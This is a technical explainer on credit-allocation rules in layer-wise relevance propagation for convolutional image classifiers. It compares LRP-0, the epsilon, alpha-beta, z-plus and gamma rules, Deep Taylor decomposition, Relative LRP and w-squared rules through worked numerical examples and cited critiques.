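# Credit-allocation rules in attribution methods for convolutional image classifiers

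## What an attribution rule does in a convolutional network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "rooster" or "boat". An attribution method divides one of those scores among the pixels, giving each pixel a number for how much it counted for or against the class. These numbers form an attribution map, usually shown as a heat map, a coloured layer over the picture, often with red for the highest numbers and blue for the lowest.

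The main use of such maps is to check whether a classifier's correct answers rest on relevant parts of the image. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recall a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Its accuracy did not reveal this, but a map that credits the tag does. A map depends on the rule for dividing credit as well as on the network. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they count the rule for passing credit through the network among five choices that determine what the attribution scores mean. In convolutional networks, that rule typically works backwards from the classifier's output score, one layer at a time. Two rules applied to the same network and image can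 credit quite different parts of the image.

### The parts of the classifier

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network processes these numbers with neurons, units that each hold one number, called an activation. To compute its activation, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every later picture.

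The usual nonlinear function in these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(t) = max(0, t)). Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, report that ReLU and its close variants remain dominant in convolutional networks, while large language models tend to use smoother functions that seldom output exactly zero. They also consider convolutional networks still fundamental to computer vision, despite competition from transformers.

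Neurons are arranged in layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation from the layer below, while in a convolutional layer each neuron receives only a small patch, such as 3 by 3. All the neurons in one output grid use the same nine weights, which form a filter. In effect, the filter slides across the image and produces one number at each stop, high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter and low elsewhere. A layer has many filters, each with its own output grid, or channel. Pooling layers then shrink the grids. Max pooling, the most common kind, replaces each small patch with its largest value (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

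*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a standard design in which blocks of convolution, ReLU and pooling are followed by a few fully connected layers. The final layer has one neuron per class, and that neuron's activation before any further processing is the class score, or logit. VGG-16, a 2014 network on which many attribution papers run their tests, has 16 convolutional and fully connected layers and 138 million weights, and uses about 15.5 billion multiply-add operations to classify one image.

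A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods normally explain a class's logit instead of its probability, because the probability of "rooster" also rises when the logits of the other classes fall. A map of the probability would therefore mix evidence for a rooster with evidence against a boat. The method can explain the logit of any class, so it can also show what in the picture supports "boat". Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the method explains a different class.

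### Passing credit backwards

For a single linear neuron the division of credit looks easy. The output is a sum, and each input supplies one term of it. That term is the input's contribution:

z_ij = a_i w_ij

where a_i is the activation of input i and w_ij the weight of its link to neuron j. Samek and colleagues compare this with a simpler candidate, the weight alone, which tells how strongly the output would react to a change in the input. The weight is the same for every picture, so it cannot tell whether the feature was there. The contribution can, and it has a meaningful sign: in a network that separates city scenes from everything else, buildings should score above zero and trees below.

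A deep network is not one sum but millions of them, nested. Propagation methods deal with this by treating one layer at a time. Each neuron holds some amount of credit, its relevance R, which can be negative. The process starts at the top, where the neuron of the chosen class receives its own logit as relevance and all other class neurons receive none. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to its inputs, and an input collects what arrives from all the neurons above it:

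R_i = sum over j of s_ij R_j

Here s_ij is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. Suppose an input feeds two neurons, with relevances 2 and 4, and its share is one half in the first and one quarter in the second. The input then receives 1 + 1 = 2. This step repeats layer by layer from the output back to the pixels. The formula for the shares is the propagation rule, and the family of methods that apply such rules in this way is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015.

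What should constrain the shares? The usual demand is conservation, the property that the total relevance is the same in every layer. It holds whenever the shares of each neuron add up to one:

sum over i of R_i = sum over j of (sum over i of s_ij) R_j = sum over j of R_j

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, liken this to an electrical circuit, in which the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it, and so the total is preserved from end to end. If conservation holds all the way down, the pixel scores add up to the logit, and one can say that such a part of the picture supplied such a part of the score. For a colour picture the three scores of a pixel are simply added. (Some gradient methods, as Ayyar and colleagues note, take the largest of the three channel values instead, which breaks the sum.)

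In practice, relevance is only approximately conserved. A bias adds to the neuron's sum without belonging to any input, so any relevance assigned to the bias never reaches a pixel. Some rules also deliberately discard a little relevance to suppress noise.

Conservation is also a weak requirement, because it fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided. Suppose a max-pooling neuron has relevance 8 and its patch has activations 4, 3, 1 and 0. The original LRP method gave all the relevance to the largest activation, which yields 8, 0, 0 and 0. Montavon and colleagues preferred to divide it in proportion to activation, which yields 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both divisions conserve the total. The first matches the network's computation, since only the largest value went forward, but a slight change in the image that raises the 3 above the 4 would move all the relevance to another neuron. The second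 avoids this jump but credits neurons whose values the network discarded.

### A convolution as a mostly zero matrix

The same freedom exists at every weighted link, and in a convolutional layer it raises a further question: which links are there at all? Any layer of this kind, fully connected or convolutional, amounts to multiplying the list of input activations by a table of weights, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. In a fully connected layer the whole table holds trained weights. Dumoulin and Visin write out the table for a convolution, using a picture of 4 by 4 pixels and a filter of 3 by 3. The filter fits into four positions, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Its first row, with the pixels read from left to right and top to bottom, is

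w00 w01 w02 0 w10 w11 w12 0 w20 w21 w22 0 0 0 0 0

Nine entries hold the filter and seven hold zero. The other rows contain the same nine weights, shifted.

Zeros are still a minority of the matrix entries in a picture this small, but they become the majority as the picture grows, because the filter stays the same size. With one channel of 224 by 224 pixels there are 50,176 inputs, and a 3 by 3 filter links each output to 9 of them, so the other 50,167 entries in that output's row are zero. Without padding at the border the filter has 222 by 222 positions, so the full matrix has about 2.47 billion entries, of which 443,556, or roughly one in 5,600, can differ from zero. Those entries hold only nine different numbers. Adding channels does not change the proportion, since with three colour channels each output is linked to 27 of 150,528 inputs.

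A convolution can also be derived from a fully connected layer by placing two restrictions on its weights. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* does this for a row of eight inputs and eight outputs, which have 64 weights between them. Requiring the same treatment at every position leaves 15 distinct weights, one for each possible offset between input and output. Limiting each output to the input at its own position and the immediate neighbours sets all but three of those to zero. A link that the architecture leaves out is therefore equivalent to a weight held at zero. The resulting pattern is called doubly-block Toeplitz, which *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) contrasts with the dense, unstructured matrix of a fully connected layer.

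Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, uses the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The entries for missing connections are still zero, so no gradient passes between unconnected units. A propagation rule need not have this property, because its designer chooses the shares of credit.

### Three kinds of zero

A contribution is the product of two factors, so it is zero if the first factor is zero, the second is zero, or both are. These three cases look identical in the neuron's sum.

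The first is a silent activation, an input that ReLU has set to zero because its own sum was negative. The link then carries nothing, whatever its weight. Which neurons fall silent depends on the picture, and Tasou and colleagues call this kind of sparsity ephemeral because it has to be found again for each input. Exceptions include "dead" neurons, which have shifted during training to a state where they give zero for every picture. Such zeros can occur in many places. One early layer of the Inception-V3 network has 1,401,920 input and output activations, compared with 9,216 weights.

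The second reason is a zero weight. The link exists, but its input has no effect on the neuron even when active. Exact zeros come mostly from pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller or faster, and they are the same for every image. A link that contributes zero for either reason is called a zero-valued connection.

The third kind of zero is a missing connection, where the architecture does not link a pair of neurons. Nearly all the zeros in the large matrix above are of this kind. A pixel can still affect the class score despite a missing connection in one layer, because neurons in later layers draw on wider patches of the image. After two 3 by 3 convolutions, a neuron already draws on 5 by 5 pixels.

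A zero weight is equivalent to a missing connection, because replacing one with the other leaves the network's scores unchanged for every image. A zero activation is different, because the same input might be nonzero for another image.

### Five inputs and one neuron

A layer small enough to work out by hand contains all of these cases except the missing connection. It has one neuron, no bias and five inputs:

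| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2, and ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output is also 2. We treat this output as the chosen class score, so the neuron's relevance is 2 too. To illustrate a missing connection, we add a sixth neuron to the lower layer with no link to the neuron above.

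The output of 2 could be credited entirely to input 1, since its contribution equals the output and inputs 2 and 3 cancel. But input 2 raised the output and input 3 lowered it, and a map that omits both hides these opposing effects. Inputs 4 and 5 both contributed nothing, but raising the activation of input 4 from 0 to 1 would increase the output from 2 to 5, while raising that of input 5 from 1 to 2 would have no effect. Conservation does not determine whether input 4 should receive credit for being inactive. Giving 2 to input 1 and nothing to the rest conserves relevance, and so does giving 0.4 to each of the five. A rule that passes relevance to few inputs is a sparse rule, and one that spreads it over many or all of them is a dense rule.

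### How to tell a good map from a bad one

It is impossible to choose between such rules by arithmetic alone, and, as Sarpong and Commey point out, there is no correct map to compare their results with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own biases. Some tests aim to measure faithfulness, the degree to which the scores match what the network relies on, and others assess different qualities.

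Localization is the share of relevance that falls on the labelled object, for instance inside a hand-drawn box. Pixel-flipping removes the top-scored pixels first, for example by painting them black, and records how fast the class score falls. A steeper fall indicates a better map. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have scores of equal size and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the relevance. Robustness is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly, and one common measure is the largest change in the map that any sufficiently small change in the picture can cause. The randomization check scrambles the network's weights and computes the map again, on the reasoning that a map that hardly changes cannot have been explaining what the network had learned.

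## Rules that share credit by each input's contribution

The simplest way to divide a neuron's relevance is in proportion to what each input added to its sum. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, founded LRP on this idea, and several later rules vary it. In the example layer the contributions were 2, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the neuron had a relevance of 2. Five rules divide that relevance as follows:

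| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.5) | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| z-plus | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Inputs 4 and 5 receive no credit in any row, because each share has the input's contribution as a factor and theirs is zero. The rows differ in how they treat input 3, which lowered the output, and in whether the shares add up to the full 2.

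### LRP-0 and the gradient

LRP-0, which some papers call LRP-z, uses the plain proportion:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / z_j) R_j

where z_j is neuron j's sum before ReLU, including its bias if it has one. In the example z_j and R_j are both 2, so each input receives exactly its contribution. The rule has no settings to choose. Without biases it also conserves relevance, since the shares z_ij / z_j add up to one.

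Applied throughout a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces the same map as a much simpler method, gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), showed this, and the proof works down the network one layer at a time. Write g_i for the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation a_i. The claim is that R_i = a_i g_i for every neuron. It holds at the top, where the relevance is the logit and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for every neuron j in some layer. Putting R_j = a_j g_j into the rule gives

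R_i = sum over j of (a_i w_ij / z_j) a_j g_j

If neuron j is active, ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so a_j equals z_j and the two cancel. If neuron j is silent, it has no relevance to pass on. What remains is

R_i = a_i × (sum over active j of w_ij g_j)

The bracketed expression equals g_i by the chain rule, because the derivative of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument extends it to the pixels. It also holds with max pooling as long as the largest activation receives all the relevance, since the gradient also passes only through that activation.

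In a network without biases, the pixel scores of this map add up to the logit. Montavon and colleagues explain in their 2017 tutorial that doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles the logit, and that for functions with this property, the products of inputs and derivatives sum to the function's value. With biases, the two methods still agree pixel by pixel, but the scores no longer add up to the logit.

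The match depends on ReLU. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues proved the more general result that LRP with proportional shares is ordinary backpropagation, except that the ratio of the nonlinear function's output to its input replaces its derivative. For an active ReLU neuron, both are 1. For a neuron that uses the S-shaped function tanh and has a sum of 3, the ratio is about 0.33 and the derivative about 0.01, so LRP credits a saturated neuron that contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

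For ReLU networks, then, LRP-0 adds nothing to the gradient and inherits its main weakness. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant while the same neurons stay active and jumps when one switches on or off. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth (Sixt and Landgraf, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, 2022), so in a deep network even a tiny change to the picture may cross many boundaries. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found that the gradients of standard feedforward networks look more like white noise as depth increases, and they called these gradients shattered. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. The class score can vary smoothly even when the gradient is noisy, so a noisy map need not mean that the classifier's decision is erratic.

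A small network in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows such a jump. It computes the larger of two positive inputs, x1 and x2, as half the sum of three hidden neurons' activations. The neurons apply ReLU to x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2. For inputs of 1 and 0.99, the hidden activations are 0.01, 0 and 1.99, and the output is 1. Under LRP-0, the neuron for x1 − x2 has relevance 0.005 and passes 0.5 to x1 and −0.495 to x2. The neuron for x1 + x2 passes 0.5 to x1 and 0.495 to x2, so the final scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the two inputs swap values, the output is still 1, but the scores become 0 and 1.

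A real picture has thousands of such near-ties, and if a difference of 1% decides which input gets the credit in each, the map as a whole is hard to read. One could still defend the jump, since only the larger input determines the output.

### Small denominators and the epsilon rule

LRP-0 can also produce very large shares when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. The contributions to the neuron for x1 − x2 are 1 and −0.99, and dividing them by their sum of 0.01 gives shares of 100 and −99. This did little harm because the neuron's relevance was only 0.005. When LRP-0 runs through the whole network and counts the biases, a neuron's relevance is always its activation times a derivative, so a small denominator comes with an equally small activation in the numerator.

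That protection disappears if something else sets the neuron's relevance, such as a different rule in the layer above. Suppose that input 3 of the example layer has activation 2.9 instead of 1. The contributions are then 2, 1 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1. If the layer above still assigns this neuron a relevance of 2, LRP-0 passes down 40, 20 and −58. These values still sum to 2, so a conservation check would not detect the problem.

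The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, to keep it away from zero:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))) R_j

With ε = 0.5, the inputs of the neuron whose contributions nearly cancel receive 6.67, 3.33 and −9.67. These scores add up to 0.33, so 1.67 of the neuron's relevance is lost. In the original example, where the sum was 2, the rule loses 0.4. The rule therefore discards the most relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, an effect that *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes as absorbing relevance. Some papers omit the sign and always add a positive ε. This makes no difference for an active ReLU neuron whose bias counts in z_j, but if the denominator is negative, a positive ε can push it towards zero.

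The epsilon rule can also be seen as a damped gradient. An active neuron passes on the fraction z_j / (z_j + ε) of its relevance and otherwise behaves as under LRP-0. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives this form to explain why the epsilon rule had worked better than LRP-0 as a training target, in a method that optimises a classifier's maps along with its answers. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with z_j = 0.1 passes on half its relevance, and one with z_j = 10 passes on 99%. Neurons close to switching off, which make the gradient jump, therefore lose most of their influence on the map. In the network that computes the larger of two inputs, using ε = 0.01 in the lower layer changes the scores from 1 and 0 to about 0.75 and 0.245.

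The drawback is that ε has no natural value. Whether it counts as small depends on how large the sums in a particular network are, and the losses compound with depth. If each of 16 layers discards a tenth of the relevance, only 19% reaches the pixels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used 0.001. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used 0.1 in every layer of a network that models a three-variable weather-like system, and the scores resembled gradient times input but were more smoothly distributed. For language models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead recommends computing gradient times input directly, which involves no division, because an arbitrary ε may add noise or dampen the explanation. This avoids the numerical problem but does not fix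 the shattered gradients.

### What the bias absorbs

Suppose the example neuron also has a bias of 2. Its output and relevance are then 4. LRP-0 still gives the inputs 2, 1 and −1, and the other 2 goes to the bias. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* treats the bias as an extra input neuron with a constant activation of 1 and no inputs of its own, so its share is not propagated further. With a negative bias, the inputs receive more than the neuron's output. A bias of −1, for example, would make the output 1, but the inputs would still receive a total of 2.

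The alternative is to leave the bias out of the denominator. With the bias of 2, the inputs would then receive 4, 2 and −2, which adds up to the neuron's relevance but credits the inputs with the bias's effect. Leaving the bias out also removes the protection against small denominators. If input 3 again has activation 2.9, the contributions sum to 0.1 while the output is 2.1, so the inputs receive 42, 21 and −60.9.

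Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied LRP-0 to a small network that recognises handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds, and then to VGG-16. They judged the resulting maps unrepresentative and attributed this to small denominators. That explanation fits their formula, which leaves out the bias. When the denominator includes the bias, the division cancels and LRP-0 equals gradient times input, so shattered gradients are the more likely cause of the noise.

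### Separating positive from negative contributions

Near-cancellation cannot occur if positive and negative contributions never share a denominator. The alpha-beta rule, which also goes back to Bach and colleagues, adds them up separately:

R_i = sum over j of (α z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z_ij⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their totals for the neuron. The shares add up to one because α − β = 1, with β ≥ 0. In the example, the positive contributions total 3 and the negative ones −1. With α = 2 and β = 1, inputs 1 and 2 split twice the neuron's relevance, or 4, in a two-to-one ratio, and input 3 receives −2.

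Papers differ on the sign of β. Nyiri and Gibaru write a plus sign before the second term and require α + β = 1, so the same rule has α = 2 and β = −1 in their notation. They also test α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, which in the notation used here means β = −0.5. That value is outside the permitted range and gives inhibiting inputs positive relevance. In the example, inputs 1, 2 and 3 would score 0.67, 0.33 and 1, so input 3, the only one that lowered the output, would appear to support it most.

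The alpha-beta rule lets a heat map show evidence against a class without the extreme values of LRP-0. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) recommended α = 2 and β = 1 because it produced sharp, attractive heat maps for a wide range of networks. Sharpness makes a map easy to read but is not evidence that the map is faithful to the network. The 2017 tutorial reported that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

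The rule's weakness is that β fixes the amount of negative relevance in advance. If input 3 had contributed −0.01 instead of −1, the output would have been 2.99, and with α = 2 and β = 1 this almost irrelevant input would have received −2.99. If a neuron has no negative contributions, no input can receive the negative part, so in the usual implementation, where a small constant prevents division by zero, the neuron passes on twice its relevance. Even where the total relevance stays constant, its absolute size grows. In the original example, a relevance of 2 turns into scores whose absolute values add up to 6.

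Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part altogether and leaves the z-plus rule:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺) R_j

Excitation Backprop (Zhang et al., 2016) uses this rule in every layer. Its shares are never negative and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities for a random walk that starts at the class neuron and moves to one input at each layer. A pixel's score is proportional to the chance that the walk ends at that pixel.

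The z-plus rule avoids near-cancellation, has no parameter to tune, and produces smoother maps. For the network that computes the larger of two inputs, it gives scores of 0.505 and 0.495 when the inputs are 1 and 0.99, and swapping the inputs changes each score by only 0.01. However, the rule leaves inhibition out of the explanation. Raising the activation of input 3 from 1 to 2.9 lowers the example neuron's output from 2 to 0.1, yet inputs 1 and 2 still split the neuron's relevance two to one, and input 3 still receives none. A z-plus map can't show evidence against a class, and in deep networks it may hardly change when a different class is explained. The rule also can't divide the relevance of a neuron that has no positive contributions and is active only because of a positive bias.

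The gamma rule, which dates from a 2019 overview of LRP, lies between LRP-0 and z-plus. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides in proportion as before:

R_i = sum over j of (a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / sum over k of a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺)) R_j

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all the inputs of neuron j. With γ = 1 the example contributions count as 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5, so the inputs receive four fifths, two fifths and minus one fifth of the relevance. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. Negative contributions therefore still count, and unlike under alpha-beta a small one receives a small score.

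Gamma also keeps the denominator away from zero in most cases. In an active neuron without a bias, the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, so the denominator exceeds γ times the positive total. For the neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and −2.9 and a relevance of 2, γ = 1 gives 2.58, 1.29 and −1.87, where LRP-0 gave 40, 20 and −58. The denominator can still reach zero if a positive bias keeps a neuron active when its negative contributions are larger. With a positive total of 3, a negative total of −6 and γ = 1, it is exactly zero. Nyiri and Gibaru, who used γ = 0.25, obtained very poor maps from ResNet50, a 50-layer network with skip connections. Users usually apply gamma only in some layers and choose γ by experiment.

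### The Deep Taylor justification and its critics

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely because they worked. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive them from calculus. They wanted maps that conserve relevance and contain no negative scores, and called such maps consistent. But they pointed out that consistency, like conservation, still leaves many ways to divide the credit.

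Their starting point was the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slope there. If the function f is zero at some point x̃, which they call a root, then

f(x) ≈ sum over p of (slope of f in pixel p at x̃) × (x_p − x̃_p)

and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. For a picture classified as "building", a suitable root would be the same picture with the building blurred out and everything else unchanged. Finding such a root for an entire network is slow and sometimes impossible, so Deep Taylor decomposition looks for one root per neuron.

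It first assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, R_j = a_j c_j. The relevance is then the output of a ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by c_j. To find its root, the method starts from the actual input activations and scales down those with positive weights by the same factor until the neuron's output reaches zero. In the example layer, inputs 1 and 2 shrink to a third of their size, because 2/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0. Input 1 has fallen by 4/3 and input 2 by 2/3, and both have a weight of 1, so the Taylor terms are 1.33 and 0.67. The other inputs have not changed and receive nothing, so the result is exactly the same as under the z-plus rule.

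To repeat the step one layer down, each input's relevance must also equal its activation times a nearly constant positive number. The 2017 tutorial argues that it does, because an input's activation affects its own constant only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. The derivation also requires non-negative activations, as after a ReLU, and biases of zero or below. Pixels can have negative values after preprocessing, so the first layer uses different roots and rules. The 2015 paper's formal proofs of consistency cover a network with a single hidden layer. The paper tests that case on pairs of handwritten digits, training the network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor from 4 to 9. The deep Taylor maps conserved relevance and had no negative scores, whereas a conventional Taylor expansion at the nearest root lost much of the relevance.

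Sixt and Landgraf accept the calculation for a single neuron but dispute extending it to a deep network. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, since the slope may be different elsewhere. The method does not ensure this, and applying it layer by layer does not enlarge the region. They built a three-layer network with random weights and computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 inputs. None of the four rules they tried, including z-plus, placed every root in the same region as its input. The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample refutes a general guarantee, and deeper networks usually have more and smaller regions.

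They also object to the freedom to choose roots. They prove that if the roots stay fixed while the input moves within a region, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that Deep Taylor was meant to improve on. If the roots move with the input, as they do for z-plus, their movement adds a term to the relevance of the layers below. The theory puts no limit on this term, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any map.

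The critique undermines the claim that z-plus is trustworthy because it follows from Taylor's theorem, but it does not show that z-plus maps are wrong. The rule's smoothness in the two-input network, for instance, follows from its formula and needs no Taylor expansion. Without the derivation, however, z-plus is one of many rules that conserve relevance, and the case for it has to come from tests.

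### Relative LRP and the normalized relevance measure

Relative LRP, which Nyiri and Gibaru proposed in 2025, does away with the troublesome division. Instead of dividing by the neuron's sum, it divides by M_j, the number of inputs that neuron j has:

R_i = (n_i / N) × sum over j of (z_ij / M_j) R_j

The factor n_i / N is the fraction of the next layer's neurons that input i feeds. In the example this fraction is 1 and M_j is 5, so the inputs receive 0.8, 0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. The rule has no parameter to tune, and its denominator is never close to zero.

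Nyiri and Gibaru state that Relative LRP conserves relevance up to a factor, but that factor varies between neurons. Ignoring biases and n_i / N, neuron j passes on z_j / M_j times its relevance. If two neurons have equal relevance and the same number of inputs, one with a sum of 2 passes on 100 times as much relevance as one with a sum of 0.02. This suppresses neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, but it also changes what the scores mean. Gradient times input credits each path through the network with the pixel value times all the weights on the path. Relative LRP also multiplies by the activation of every neuron on the path, so strongly active neurons dominate the map.

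Nyiri and Gibaru tested the rules by keeping only the highest-scoring parts of each image, blacking out the rest and measuring the classifier's accuracy. On pictures of cats and dogs, a network derived from VGG-16 reached 81% with the 15% of input values ranked highest by Relative LRP. With the next-best rule it reached 62%, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of 2,000 synthetic images covering 1,000 classes, Relative LRP again did better than the other rules for VGG-16, while the epsilon rule reached only about 2.5% accuracy with a quarter of the pixels. On ResNet50 the epsilon rule overflowed unless ε exceeded 1, which spoiled the maps.

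These results favour Relative LRP for finding pixels that suffice for the classification. The localization results are harder to interpret. For one image classified by VGG-16, 87% of the top fifth of pixels fell on the object under Relative LRP, against 35% under alpha-beta, but the alpha-beta rule used α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, which counts inhibition as support. Relative LRP also does not remove all small denominators. In a network with skip connections, it has to rescale the relevance from the two branches of each block before adding them, which involves dividing by sums that can be small.

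*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) uses walks, paths that pass through one neuron in each layer, to examine which of these rules conserve relevance and whether it matters if they don't. The relevance of a walk is the starting relevance of its output neuron multiplied by the share at each step down. The relevance of any group of neurons is the sum over all walks through them, like adding the probabilities of separate events, except that relevance can be negative. The total over all walks is one. This makes it possible to compare relevance across layers and to measure how much passes through two particular neurons together.

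Whether the scheme works for a rule depends on what each neuron's shares add up to. Xiong and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **The shares add up to one.** This is true of gamma and of alpha-beta with α − β = 1, so these rules conserve relevance. (For alpha-beta, the neuron must have contributions of both signs unless β is 0.)
- **The shares add up to the same positive constant for every neuron in a layer.** Alpha-beta with other settings is an example. The total changes from layer to layer, but all the scores change by the same factor, so their ranking and the look of the heat map stay the same.
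- **The shares add up to a different number for each neuron.** The epsilon rule belongs here, because its shares add up to z_j / (z_j + ε) in a neuron without a bias. It therefore changes the relative weight of the neurons, and no rescaling of the finished map can undo that.

For rules of this last kind, Xiong and colleagues divide each neuron's shares by their sum before passing relevance down, which works whenever that sum is positive. Applied to the epsilon rule, this restores conservation but also cancels the effect of ε. Dividing the shares z_ij / (z_j + ε) by their sum z_j / (z_j + ε) gives z_ij / z_j, which is LRP-0 with its small denominators. The epsilon rule therefore has to lose relevance, because that is how it suppresses neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. Relative LRP suppresses them in the same way, and its shares also add up to a different number for each neuron.

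## What zero activations, zero weights and missing connections receive

The rules in the last section all give no credit to a connection whose activation or weight is zero, because each share has the connection's contribution as a factor. A missing connection also receives no credit.

LRP-0 assigns no relevance to an input whose weight or activation is zero. This seems right for a zero weight, because the input has no effect on the neuron. A zero activation is harder to judge. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that detects vertical edges might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. If the left column of the patch is black, with pixel values of 0, and the right column is bright, with values of 2, the neuron's sum is 6. All of it comes from the three bright pixels, so LRP-0 assigns 2 to each of them and 0 to the black pixels. But the sum depends just as much on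 the black pixels, because it would be 0 if they also had values of 2.

To credit a black pixel, a rule has to divide relevance by something other than the contribution. The general form is

R_i = sum over j of (q_ij / sum over k of q_kj) R_j

where q_ij is any non-negative measure of how much input i matters to neuron j, and k runs over all the neuron's inputs. Relevance is conserved for any choice of q, provided that at least one input of each neuron has a q above zero. Three choices are common, and in the example layer they divide the relevance of 2 as follows:

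| Rule | q_ij | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 (activation 0) | Input 5 (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-squared | w_ij² | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Box, bounds 0 and 2 | z_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the box rule, l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values input i can take. The term w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise.

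All three rules credit both sides of the edge. W-squared and the box rule (again with bounds of 0 and 2) give 1 to each of the six pixels in the outer columns, while flat gives 0.67 to each of the nine pixels, including those in the middle column, where the filter's weights are zero.

### Squared weights

The w-squared rule comes from Deep Taylor decomposition, like z-plus, but uses a different root (the input values at which a neuron's output reaches zero). For z-plus, Montavon and colleagues shrink only the inputs with positive weights. If the inputs can take any value, they use the nearest root instead, and the shortest way there moves every input in proportion to its weight:

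x̃_i = x_i − w_ij z_j / (sum over k of w_kj²)

In the example, z_j is 2 and the squared weights add up to 12. Inputs 1 and 2 fall by 1/6, input 3 rises by 1/6, and input 4 falls by 1/2, from 0 to −0.5. Multiplying each fall by the input's weight, with the rise counted as a negative fall, gives the scores in the table. Input 4 receives 75% of the relevance because its weight is the largest, and its activation doesn't affect its share.

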